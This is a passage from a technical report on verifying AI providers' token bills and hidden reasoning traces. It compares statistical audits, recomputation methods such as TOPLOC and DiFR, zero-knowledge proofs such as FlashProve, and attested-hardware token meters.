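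If the provider overcounts, the score M tends to grow exponentially. The researchers used λ = 0.07 for Llama-3.2-1B. At that value and without random variation, one extra token per output would multiply M by 1.07 each time, and M would pass 20 at the 45th output. With three extra tokens per output, M would pass 20 at the 16th.

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated providers that served three small models and answered short questions from a public chatbot site. They ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each model, with up to 100 outputs per audit, and none raised a false alarm. They detected the dishonest providers, which overstated each output's length by up to about three tokens, within about 70 outputs. The audit also worked when the provider ran a compressed version of the model and the auditor used the original.

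If customers have saved the reported splits, an auditor can also apply the test to old bills, and so could still catch a provider that stops overcounting when an audit begins. For a closed model, though, the auditor would need privileged access to the model's probabilities.

The test can't check a hidden trace, because the estimate depends on the exact text. When the text is known, the token count can vary only with how the text is split into tokens, and the model usually splits it in much the same way. Without the text, the auditor would have to estimate the trace's length from the prompt and answer, as PALACE does, and the errors would be hundreds or thousands of tokens.

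### Why variation in length limits the audits

Part of that error would remain even with a perfect prediction method, because the same prompt produces responses of different lengths. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sent each prompt 16 times to two small models without reasoning training, using the same settings. A typical response differed from the median length for its prompt by 11.5% to 18.2%, depending on the model and the task. For six example prompts, the longest response was two to four times the median. The best predictor in the study used the model's internal state, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this predictor missed the median by an average of 57 tokens, and individual responses differed from the median by an average of 43.

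*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) found that turning on reasoning increased the variance of output length by up to 2.91 times, and so the standard deviation by up to about 1.7 times. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 may solve the same problem with a short trace on one attempt and a long, laborious one on another, while the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 are steadier. CoIn and PALACE used DeepSeek-R1 traces, so their error rates may not carry over to other models.

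Suppose an auditor used the sequential test with predicted trace lengths. If the predictions were right on average and the auditor chose the best λ, the number of responses needed to flag a dishonest provider would be roughly

responses ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) × (σ / I)²

where I is the average number of tokens that the provider adds and σ is the typical gap (the standard deviation) between the predicted and the true length. The approximation holds when I is much smaller than σ.

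With α = 0.05, the factor 2 × ln(1/α) is about 6. In an invented example, traces average 5,000 tokens and σ is 3,000. A provider that added 10%, or 500 tokens, could expect to be flagged after about 216 responses. If it added 2%, or 100 tokens, the auditor would need about 5,400. Halving the inflation quadruples the number of responses needed. A customer with a few dozen requests couldn't detect either amount, but a regulator with millions of records could, if the predictions were right on average.

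That last condition is the hard one to meet. If the predictions were 7% too low, an honest provider would seem to be inflating its counts by about 7%, and collecting more data would only make the false accusation look more certain. To avoid accusing honest providers, the auditor has to allow a margin at least as large as the plausible bias, and a dishonest provider can overcharge within that margin. A 7% overcharge on reasoning tokens that should cost $1 million is $70,000. PALACE's total errors for Qwen2.5-1.5B ranged from 5% to 17% on questions similar to its training data. A new version of the provider's model or a change to the default effort setting could increase the bias.

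CoIn doesn't predict a length, so this kind of bias doesn't affect it. But its auditor can't use length as a second check, because trace lengths vary naturally. If a trace passes the matching heads but is three times as long as usual, the problem may have been hard for the model.

Response times vary too much to be a reliable check on hidden token counts. Lin and colleagues sent questions repeatedly to OpenAI's own GPT-4o service and found that the standard deviation of the response time for maths questions was 63% of the mean. Timing was useful for the GPT-5.6 chess logs because the output count implied a speed more than 20 times the usual one, but it wouldn't reveal a 10% overcount in a single response.

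### Evidence that comes from the provider

All three audits also depend on material from the provider being audited. In CoIn, the provider computes the fingerprints. In PALACE, it supplies the traces that the auditor model learns from. In the sequential test, it reports the splits and, for a closed model, gives access to the probabilities. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a provider that supplies this evidence can pass all three audits while over-reporting token counts.

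The audits test whether the provider's records are consistent and plausible, but not whether its hardware did the work. A Merkle tree, for instance, proves that the provider hasn't changed its records since it committed to them, but the records could have been false from the start. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence of honesty if the provider had a reason to cheat and knew how the audit worked.

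The audits are better suited to finding mistakes than fraud, because a provider with a faulty meter isn't trying to pass the audit. In the worst of the chess calls from the first section, OpenAI's record listed about 22 times as many output tokens as reasoning tokens. If OpenAI had committed to the trace as CoIn requires, the tree would have had far too few entries for the bill. PALACE's predictions are often wrong by a third or a half, but a 22-fold gap would still stand out.

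Chen and colleagues, whose audit of 15 resellers appeared in the previous section, compare visible answers, so their method doesn't rely on evidence from the provider. Their auditor sends each of 20 questions in two separate requests, one of which adds an instruction that encourages a longer answer. An honest service's answers should be much longer with the instruction. If the provider is already padding its answers, the instruction has less effect. A question scores one point if the answer grows by 60% or less, and two if it doesn't grow at all. The auditor flags the service if the three highest scores add up to at least 3.

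Comparing two answers to the same question removes much of the variation between questions. In tests on four open-weight models, the audit raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average as the share of padded requests varied from none to all. The false alarm rate averaged less than 2% but reached 7.3% for one model when its instructions included "You are a helpful assistant." With 50 questions, the average alarm rate rose to 94.4%.

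The results for the live services are less clear-cut. Six of the seven flagged resellers scored exactly 3, the minimum for a flag. Chen and colleagues set that threshold using open-weight models rather than the GPT models the resellers advertised, so a small difference between models could have produced a flag.

The method also assumes that customers can see every token they pay for. If the trace is hidden, the auditor would have to compare two counts that both came from the provider. Checking those counts requires evidence of the computation itself, which could come from rerunning the request, a cryptographic proof or attested hardware.

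## Rerunning logged answers to check the model and the length

Recomputation means running a logged request again. The provider logs the full prompt, the trace, the answer and the random seed, a number that fixes every random draw the software makes. A trusted party with a copy of the model's weights picks some logged requests and checks whether the model would have produced the tokens in the logged trace and answer.

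### Checking a whole trace at once

A model needs about 10,000 passes to write a 10,000-token trace, because each token depends on the ones before it. The auditor already has all the tokens, so they can run the whole trace through the model in a single pass. This gives the scores the model would have assigned to every possible next token at each position, and the auditor checks whether the logged tokens fit those scores.

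This pass takes about as many arithmetic operations as writing the trace, but it is faster because the machine doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, while *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times in practice. The lower figure is probably the better guide for large services, because a busy provider already spreads each fetch over many customers, which leaves less time to save.

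### Why honest reruns don't match exactly

If an auditor generates an answer again from the same prompt and seed, the new text often differs from the logged one even when the provider is honest.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the machine adds from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling, so the same model's scores vary slightly between runs. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts then diverge.

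Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 80 different outputs to one prompt run 1,000 times with the randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial services, also with the randomness off. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

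Feeding in the logged tokens prevents the texts from diverging, but the auditor still has to decide how large a difference in the scores to accept. The usual method is to run the claimed model on several legitimate setups, record how much they differ, and set a threshold that almost all of them pass. Including more setups reduces false alarms but makes cheating harder to detect. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to another common software library changed the results about as much as a cost-cutting shortcut they wanted to detect, so they left that library out of the legitimate set. Software that fixes the order of the additions can produce exact matches, but only if the auditor uses the same code and type of chip as the provider.

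### TOPLOC's fingerprints

TOPLOC compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its scores. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and stores them as a fingerprint. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones.

To save space, the provider stores a polynomial that passes through the 128 points, each an activation's position and value. The polynomial has 128 two-byte coefficients, and another two bytes record how the positions were encoded, for a total of 258 bytes. A 10,000-token trace would need about 81 kilobytes, compared with about 82 megabytes for the full activations of an 8-billion-parameter model.

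The auditor recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects a fingerprint if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8. In honest reruns on different chips and software, at least 100 exponents matched and the average mantissa difference never exceeded 6.3.

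Ong and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 prompts, generating 2,048 tokens for each prompt. TOPLOC accepted every fingerprint from the right model and rejected every one from a wrong model. It also detected every case in which the provider had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement.

These were large changes. A provider can also save money by quantizing the model, or storing its numbers with fewer bits. In preliminary tests, the gap between 8-bit and 16-bit versions was small, and Ong and colleagues say TOPLOC might distinguish them reliably only when the auditor's setup matches the provider's.

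A bigger problem for billing is that TOPLOC doesn't check where the text came from. A provider could have a cheaper model write the trace, then run it once through the claimed model and record genuine fingerprints. It could do the same with 2,000 tokens of filler. Karvonen and colleagues call TOPLOC's check a proof of "reconstructability", because it shows only that the claimed model can process the text and produce those activations.

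### Checking the random draws with DiFR

Token-DiFR, the main method in the DiFR paper, uses the seed to test whether the model would have chosen each token. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + T × noise

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The seed determines the noise, so an auditor with the same seed can compute the same totals, apart from rounding. For each position, the auditor calculates

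gap = highest total − total of the logged token

The gap is zero if the auditor's run produces the logged token, which happens for more than 98% of tokens when the provider is honest. A small gap suggests that two tokens were nearly tied and rounding changed which one was picked. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, only one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. When the provider used a 4-bit version, one in 100 had a gap above 1.04. With the wrong seed, one in ten had a gap above 2.16.

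The auditor caps extreme gaps, then averages the gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the average distinguished a 4-bit version from an honest one almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, which is less of a problem for reasoning models because a single trace can be that long. The hardest change to detect was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from several hardware setups, the basic test remained unreliable even with 10,000 tokens.

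A related method, Activation-DiFR, compresses activations with a random projection and needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit versions of the model from two tokens, but like TOPLOC, it doesn't check the random draws.

The seed makes a rerun useful for checking length. Inserted filler would fail Token-DiFR, because the model wouldn't have drawn those tokens with that seed. The customer or auditor should choose the seed, since a provider that chose it could generate several traces and bill for the longest. Speculative decoding complicates the check, because the provider also has to log how the software selected each token. Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to do this but haven't tested it.

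With the temperature at zero, there are no random draws, so the auditor needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the right model only for requests with a temperature of zero.

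### How many answers to check

Checking every answer would be expensive, but a random sample can be enough. If a provider misreports a fraction f of its requests and the auditor checks n of them,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the provider misreports 1% of requests, an auditor who checks 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one misreported request. If it misreports 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Checking 300 works about as well for a billion requests as for a million. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of 50 cents per 10,000 tokens, generating 300 traces of 10,000 tokens each would cost $150, and checking them should cost less.

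The provider must commit to the log before it learns which requests the auditor will check. It should also send each customer a commitment with the bill. Otherwise it could log 10,000 tokens for the auditor and charge the customer for 12,000.

A provider might limit its cheating to a few very long traces. The auditor can counter this by selecting requests with probability proportional to their billed tokens. Then 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a false bill if false bills account for 1% of all billed tokens.

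The formula assumes that a check always detects a false report. If a check detects one only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)^n. In an example from *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and checking one of those requests has only a 1% chance of detecting the cheating. About 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of catching the provider. In the paper's experiments, a check detected 8-bit versions of a model in 1.3% to 10.3% of requests, and much smaller models in 42% to 99%.

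False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once. Guo and colleagues therefore set their threshold so that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 should fail, and they reject a provider only if at least four of 3,000 daily checks fail. An honest provider would then be rejected on fewer than one day in ten million. The provider in their example would have at least a 30% chance of being rejected each day, and would almost certainly be rejected within a month. However, they extrapolated the false alarm rate from a few thousand requests, so it is less certain than the detection rates.

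### Tests that use only the answers

Without logs, a customer can still compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues found that most of these tests fail to detect a quantized model. Their classifiers, trained on 10,000 texts from each version of a model, distinguished the 8-bit version from the original with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores didn't help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

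They also tried model equality testing, which measures whether two sets of answers are likely to come from the same distribution. The test detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time for smaller models and did better for larger ones. But when the provider used the quantized version for only a fifth of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false alarm rate. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, says the test's developers had reported a median detection rate of 77.4% over a wider range of changes.

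Cai and colleagues got the strongest signal from log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. These are sensitive enough to reveal quantization, but they also vary with the software and hardware. In March 2025, four of the eleven services the team surveyed didn't provide log-probabilities. A provider could also send genuine ones only when it suspects an audit.

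All of these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, but the auditor doesn't always have to run it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that compares one-token answers from a service with those from a trusted deployment, such as the developer's own service. An audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens. The test could catch a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's own service.

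None of these tests can verify a bill, because a provider could run the right model, pass them all, and still add 5,000 tokens to the count of a hidden trace.

### What a match shows about length

If a rerun with the seed succeeds, the claimed model would have produced the logged tokens from the logged prompt. The auditor can then count the tokens and compare the total with the bill. For a hidden trace, this count is much stronger evidence than a predicted length.

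The auditor should also look for any position where the rerun ends the trace but the log continues. Suppose the model draws the end marker after 3,000 tokens, and the provider deletes it and lets the model continue to 6,000. The model really did sample every later token, so only one token in the log is wrong, and an average over all 6,000 would barely change.

A match doesn't prove that the thinking was necessary. If the provider adds an instruction to think longer and logs it, the numbers will still match, and the auditor can catch this only by reading the logged prompt. Omitting the instruction from the log would be risky for the provider, because the rerun would use a different prompt, and TOPLOC detected every such change in its tests. If the model learned to ramble during training, the auditor can't detect that by reading the prompt.

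A rerun also can't find work that the provider never logged. If the provider runs eight attempts and logs only the one it returns, the log will still pass the check. This wouldn't inflate the bill, but a regulator measuring total compute would miss seven-eighths of it. Finding that work requires other evidence, such as the machines' power use.

### Who could hold the weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun an open-weight model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that for closed models, only the provider can use these methods to check the service. Such internal checks can still be useful. The researchers mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

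A developer could check companies that resell its model, because it already has the weights. A regulator or an independent laboratory checking the developer would need a copy of the weights, enough hardware to run the model, and enough security to prevent theft. An auditor could instead work on the developer's premises, but would then have to trust the developer's machines. In either case, the auditor might see customers' private prompts.

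The auditor also needs to know that the committed weights belong to the advertised model. A provider could commit to a small model from the start and sell it under a larger model's name, and every rerun would match. For open models, the auditor can check the committed weights against the published ones, but for closed models someone has to verify this another way, perhaps by testing the model's abilities.

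Some newer methods let an auditor check the computation without a copy of the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the weights and to every activation in a run. The auditor picks an output value at random, and the provider reveals the activations and weights that produced it. The auditor checks that calculation, then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the process until reaching the input.

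For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. A full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds to produce on the same machine. But if a provider changes a single value in a layer of 4,096, checking one random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 12,000 paths. None of the researchers' attempted forgeries succeeded, but better ones might. Each check also reveals some of the weights. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) checks selected layers in a similar way, which adds less than 1% to the provider's running time. A valid commitment in this system doesn't prove where the committed values came from.

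In IMMACULATE, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof after receiving the answer. The provider reruns the request at full precision and proves how far the recomputed scores are from the logged ones, without revealing the weights. The auditor doesn't see other customers' prompts either. Logging slowed the service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original request. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the method also detects inflated token counts, but they argue mathematically that it does, because the extra tokens would be steps that the model never took.

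*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on systems that run a model on encrypted text. The customer hides three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a precomputed list. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, and its chance of guessing their positions in a 100-token prompt is about 1 in 177,000. Rounding changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total, while one extra step of training changed them by at least 471.

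The first version of Pal and colleagues' method has a loophole, since a provider could skip some tokens and hope that none of them is a test token. A second version closes it by adding a hidden signal to every token. This version was about 15 times faster than a full cryptographic proof, but Llama-2-7B still took 2,260 seconds to write 100 tokens. At that rate, a 10,000-token trace would take more than two and a half days. The method also requires public weights and a trusted party to prepare the list. The customer decrypts the output at every step, so a provider couldn't use the method and keep the trace secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that covers hidden reasoning without revealing the trace or the weights, which would bring rerunning closer to a full cryptographic proof.

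## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

Rerunning a request requires someone trustworthy to hold a copy of the weights. A cryptographic proof lets customers check that the right model produced the answer while the provider keeps the weights private. The provider can also run the model on attested hardware, a protected processor that signs a statement of which code it is running. Proofs rely mostly on mathematics but take a lot of extra computation. Attested hardware adds little computation, but customers have to trust the chip maker and the software inside the protected area.

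### How a proof links an answer to a model

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to each answer, showing, for example, that the model with this commitment produces this output when given this input.

Completeness means an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes the check. Soundness means a dishonest provider has practically no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the customer learns nothing about the weights.

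Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and a proof would be of little use if checking it meant repeating every multiplication. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a shortcut. Suppose the input is the row (2, 3) and the weights are the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The correct output is (17, 14), because 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14. To check both numbers at once, pick a random number z and test one equation:

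17 + 14z = 2 × (1 + 4z) + 3 × (5 + 2z)

With z = 10, both sides equal 157. If the provider had reported (17, 15), the left side would be 167 and the check would fail. The false output (27, 13) also gives 157, but only when z is exactly 10. The provider must therefore commit to the output before it learns z, and z must come from such a large range that a lucky match is almost impossible. In practice, the provider computes z by hashing its commitments, so changing the output also changes z.

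Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the shortcut check needs about two million. The provider runs this check inside the proof, where the customer can't see the weights.

These proof systems work with integers, while language models normally use rounded decimals, so the provider has to convert the model first. Some steps, such as exponentials, are also hard to express as additions and multiplications. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) stores the results of such steps in tables and proves that the model looked up the right entry. On three small models, the tables left measured prediction quality unchanged to two decimal places.

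### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two threats, a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the output. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no back-and-forth between provider and customer.

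The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, because some of its layers contain 128 "experts", or specialized parts of the network, and send each token to one of these and a shared expert. FlashProve does the work of proving only for the experts that ran. It also proves that the model picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

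Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The provider produces each proof from its records after the customer has received the answer. A single H100, an Nvidia AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, is enough because the weights stay in the machine's main memory and move to the GPU in pieces.

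One request takes about 58 seconds to prove. Batches are more efficient because the requests share part of the work of checking the weights, and 24 requests take about 223 seconds. Each request has 1,024 tokens, so the rate is

24 × 1,024 / 223 ≈ 110 tokens per second

The proof for one request is 18.78 megabytes. A customer can check it without a GPU in about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

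Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same requests normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load the team tested. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese article on the technical report, the comparison was with prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text in a single pass. Generating text usually takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the ratio for a long reasoning trace might be lower, though probably still large.

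Few providers would accept that overhead for every answer, but they could prove a random sample, as with reruns. Proving one request in 1,000 would add at most about 9% to the GPU time. Proving 300 requests, the sample size from the previous section, would take one H100 about 48 minutes if every request fitted into 1,024 tokens.

### Why the prototype doesn't cover a reasoning trace

FlashProve can't prove a 20,000-token trace, because the prompt and output together can have at most 1,024 tokens. Without that limit, proving the trace at 110 tokens per second would take about three minutes.

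Cutting the trace into 20 pieces wouldn't solve this, because the 20,000th token depends on the previous 19,999. A proof based on only the last 1,024 tokens would describe a different calculation, which might well have produced another token.

The three-minute figure is also too optimistic, because the rate of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens in the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered only the first output token after the prompt. If every token of the trace needed its own proof, 20,000 proofs in batches of 24 would take more than two days and fill about 376 gigabytes.

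One proof can cover more than one token. 孙 reports that the team also checked every token of the replies and found no measurable increase in proving time. Counting only reply tokens, the rate was 39.1 per second. At that rate, 20,000 tokens would take about eight and a half minutes. This estimate assumes that proving time per token stays the same in a longer context, but attention takes more computation as the text grows.

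FlashProve also covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score (Radar Digital, *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models*, 2026). Reasoning models usually draw tokens at random, so an honest trace would fail the check at the first token that wasn't the highest-scoring one. In a more advanced system, the provider could commit to a random seed and prove the random draws too, much as Token-DiFR checks them in reruns.

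Rounding causes another mismatch. The team converted public 4-bit weights into an integer version of Maverick, and the proofs apply to that version. If a provider served customers the usual version, the two versions could choose different tokens when the top candidates were nearly tied, and some honestly generated answers would fail verification. The provider could avoid this by serving the integer version, if its quality were good enough.

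Hidden reasoning is a further obstacle. FlashProve hides the weights, but the customer needs the input and output to check the proof, and a reasoning model's output includes the trace. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could hide the trace too. The provider would commit to the trace and prove that it has 20,000 tokens, that the committed model wrote it in response to the prompt, that it ends where the model generated the end marker, and that the model generated the visible answer from it. The customer would learn the length of the trace but not its contents. FlashProve-Next, mentioned in the previous section, aims for a proof of this kind.

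The limit on length may be easier to overcome. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a system that the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026, with a window of about 16,000 tokens. That window would be long enough for many traces, although the company calls its benchmarks alpha results.

### How FlashProve compares with other systems

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has been a common test case for these proofs. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, less than 1% of the number Maverick uses for each token. In 2024, proving one GPT-2 calculation took about an hour. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to less than 25 seconds.

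The table compares four newer systems with zkGPT. The teams used different hardware, so the speeds are only a rough guide.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One output token | Under 25 seconds |
| NANOZK | GPT-2 | One pass through the model | 8.6 minutes, including setup |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | Every generated token | 86 tokens per minute |
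| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | A pass over 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One or more reply tokens in a 1,024-token window | 110 tokens per second, including the prompt |

NANOZK proves each layer of the model separately and uses commitments to show that the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each layer's proof is 6.9 kilobytes and takes about 23 milliseconds to check, so the proofs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 total 83 kilobytes. With 12 machines or processes in parallel, proving takes 3.2 minutes instead of 8.6. A customer could ask for proofs of only the most important layers, but as Wang acknowledges, a provider could then cheat on the others.

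ZK-DeepSeek, the system that uses the matrix shortcut, is a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The provider cuts the matrices into small segments, proves each one, and merges the proofs in pairs until one proof covers the whole calculation. The final proof is the same size regardless of the model's size.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a customer would need to check a token bill, because it covers every token that the model generates. It reports proving speeds of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open-weight model from Google, and checking the result takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the Gemma rate, 20,000 tokens would take almost four hours to prove. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute, at which 20,000 tokens would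 take about 11 minutes.

FlashProve's main advance is therefore speed on a large model. VerInf's proof of the same model was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. The VerInf team used a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, which explains some of the difference but not why the proof is thousands of times larger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, a researcher at the University of Illinois, on how quickly the resources needed for such proofs have fallen. Real-time proofs for leading models look increasingly plausible within a few years.

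### Correct results and actual work

FlashProve's guarantees depend on its software as well as its mathematics. Anthropic used Claude to help build it, and Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but Pogorelec explains that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. A bug in the fast verifier could let a false proof through.

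Even a flawless proof verifies only the result of a calculation, not when or how often a machine performed it. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same answer, so a provider could generate the answer to a common prompt once, store it, and sell it to 1,000 customers with a valid proof each time. Each customer would get exactly what the model would have written, but the provider would have used far less compute than the total token count suggests.

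A proof can still show that a model did at least a given amount of work. In one of Anthropic's proposed uses, a software developer would prove that a model had used at least a million tokens to look for flaws in a piece of code and found none. At 110 tokens per second, that would take one H100 about two and a half hours, ignoring the context limit. The proof would confirm that the model wrote a million tokens, but not that it searched well, since it could have used most of them to reread the same harmless function.

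### How attested hardware works

With attested hardware, the provider runs its software in an enclave, a protected area of the machine that the rest of the system can't read or change. When the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. This signed statement is called an attestation. The method doesn't require a mathematical proof of each calculation.

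The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the published source code. If both checks pass, it encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that some providers also keep public logs of these attestations, so auditors can later check which code ran on a given day.

A model runs on attested hardware much as it would on an ordinary machine. The service typically slows by a few percent, mostly because data must be encrypted as it moves between the main processor and the GPU. A provider can therefore attest every request, whereas proving requests with FlashProve is practical only for a sample.

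Phala, one of the companies that sell this service, handled about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from one reseller, OpenRouter, in the month up to November 11, 2026. Proving that traffic at FlashProve's rate would have taken 4,200 to 7,900 H100s running around the clock. But attested services are still a small part of the market. According to Miller, they carry 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day.

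The leading developers are at an earlier stage. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Anthropic has said the technology could protect model weights from theft and prove that user data stays private, but that it was too early to predict what features the company might offer. The same hardware could also support a trustworthy token count, although neither of Anthropic's reasons for using it concerns billing.

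### A token meter inside the enclave

A meter could be a small program in the enclave that counts tokens and signs a receipt for each request. The customer would send a random number with each prompt, and the receipt would include it so that the provider couldn't reuse an old receipt. The receipt would also contain a hash of the prompt, a commitment to the weights, and the counts of reasoning and answer tokens. At the end of the month, the customer could add up the receipts and compare the total with the bill.

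This would work for hidden traces because the trace never has to leave the enclave. The auditor would inspect the meter's code and would not need to see the trace, the weights or the customers' prompts.

How much a receipt shows depends on what runs inside the enclave. Suppose the enclave contains only the meter, and the model runs on an ordinary server that sends its output through the meter. The server could generate 3,000 tokens with a cheap model, add 9,000 tokens of filler, and send all 12,000 to the meter, which would correctly sign for 12,000. The receipt would stop the billing department from charging for 15,000 tokens, but it wouldn't show where the 12,000 came from.

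To rule out filler, the enclave has to contain the whole process that produces the tokens. The attestation must cover the GPU and the software that runs the model and draws each token, and the enclave must check the weights against a public commitment when it loads them. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists Modelwrap, a tool from the company Tinfoil that links a commitment to the weights with the measurement of the enclave. The meter would then count the tokens that the committed model drew, and anyone could read the code to check that it adds no filler.

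The receipt should also cover any instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. If the enclave loads them from outside, the code's hash will stay the same when the provider adds "think as many steps as you can". A hash of the full input in the receipt would let an auditor detect the change later, if the auditor could see the instructions.

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. If the GPT-5.6 overcount from the first section came from repeatedly adding a running total, an enclave running the same faulty meter would have signed the inflated totals. With public code, outsiders could at least have found the fault without inferring it from their bills. A provider that didn't want to publish its code could show it to an auditor, who would vouch for its hash.

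Like a successful rerun, a correct receipt wouldn't show that the thinking was useful.

### Breaches and trust in the chip makers

Attackers have already got past the protections of services that use attested hardware, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). In the fall of 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and Miller comments that "a TEE only helps if it's used". The attack also involved a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave.

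The November attack on NEAR AI, another provider, is more worrying for token metering because the hardware worked as intended. The company ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, inside its enclave. A function for updating the model's weights could also run code, and NEAR AI hadn't set a password for it. An attacker used a second flaw to reach an unprotected function and run malicious code. An attacker with that access, or a dishonest provider that left such a flaw on purpose, might be able to change a meter's count while the attestation still showed the approved code.

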